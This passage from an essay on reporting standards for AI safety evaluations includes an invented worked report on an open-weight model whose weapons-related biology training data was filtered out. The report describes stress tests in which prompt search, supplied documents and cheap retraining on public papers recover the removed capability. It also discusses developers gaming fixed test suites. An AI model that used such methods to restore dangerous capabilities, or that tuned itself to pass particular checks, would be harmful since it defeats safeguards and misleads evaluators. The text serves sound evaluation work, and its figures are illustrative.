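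The hardest objection to answer is that reporting standards can become box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones and having five people test a draft on real model cards. Developers can still learn to satisfy any fixed list, and the 2019 checklist for adversarial examples came with a warning about this. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. A developer could similarly train a model to resist the particular fine-tuning attacks in a standard test, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone.

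A reporting standard cannot prevent this by itself, but it can make it easier to discover. If a developer states how much effort it takes to recover the removed capability, anyone with the weights can try to do it with less, but nobody can refute a statement that the developer "evaluated robustness". Standards should therefore favour specific figures and access to the model over yes-or-no questions about process.

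### A worked report

The following report is for an invented open-weight model with eight billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. Its developer filtered biology related to weapons out of the training data. Before testing, the developer set three conditions for success:

- The model scores no more than 30% on four-option biology questions when it does not see the options together, with or without documents in the prompt.
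- An adaptive prompt search finds the right answer no more than five points more often than it finds a chosen wrong one.
- Restoring the capability costs at least $1,000 in computing.

Prices assume $4 an hour for an H100 chip running at about 40% of its top speed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level of claim | Prompting did not bring the capability out unless the user supplied relevant documents. The developer does not claim that the capability is costly to restore, that the information is absent or that real-world risk fell. |
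| Data removed | The filter discarded 2.4% of the tokens, and other documents replaced them. On 2,000 hand-labelled documents, it missed 3% of the relevant ones, and 45% of those it discarded were irrelevant. Filtering used 1% as much computing as training. |
| Untreated comparison | A twin with the same design, settings and amount of data, but no filter. The developer trained each model once. The twin cost about $130,000. |
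| Direct questions | On 868 WMDP biology questions without options, the filtered model scored 26% and the twin 47%, each with a margin of about three points. Refusals and classifiers were off. **Passed.** |
| Adaptive prompts | On 100 questions with options, a search of 4,000 prompts each produced the right answer for 41% and a chosen wrong answer for 40%. **Passed.** |
| Documents in the prompt | On 400 questions with a relevant abstract supplied, the filtered model scored 68% and the twin 71%. **Failed.** |
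| Attacker budget | A skilled team with the weights and 250 million tokens of public biology papers. It made 60 retraining runs of up to two billion tokens each, half of them after rescaling the weights. The runs covered five learning rates, two optimisers and three random seeds, and cost about $16,000 in total. |
| Recovery cost | The cheapest successful run matched the twin's original 47% after 750 million tokens, or about 5,700 steps. It took 25 chip-hours and cost $100, after rescaling. Without rescaling, the cheapest run cost $120. Collecting the papers took another 60 hours of work. **Failed.** |
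| Side effects | The average on four general tests was 61.2%, compared with 61.4% for the twin. On ordinary university virology questions, the filtered model scored 52% and the twin 63%. |
| Untested routes | Live web search, compression, merging with another model and steering the activations. All four are unknown. |
| Artifacts available | The filtered weights and the training code are public. Approved testers can retrain the twin on the developer's servers. The filter's list of terms is private, but testers can submit sample documents. An outside laboratory has the attack code and repeated the cheapest run. |

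The developer would report under Xu and colleagues' method that it tested 56% of the routes it listed and passed 22%, because it listed nine, tested five and passed two. The retraining attacks count as two routes, with and without rescaling, and the model failed both.

The first two tests alone would have looked good. The filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, barely changed on the general tests, and resisted a large prompt search. A developer could publish those results, explain why it ran no retraining attacks, and still do well under STREAM. The $100 figure should change the conclusion of anyone deciding whether to release the weights, and the result with supplied documents matters to anyone planning to connect the model to a search tool.

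Each model was trained only once, so some of the 11-point loss on ordinary virology may be due to chance. The $100 covers only the successful run, and an attacker who did not know which settings worked might have to pay for several. A better attacker might find a cheaper method, and other researchers can look for one because the weights are public.

The developer could summarise this in the model card in two sentences: "We filtered weapons-related biology out of the training data, and our testers could not get it from the model by prompting unless they supplied relevant documents. They restored the capability by retraining the model on public papers, which cost about $100 in computing."
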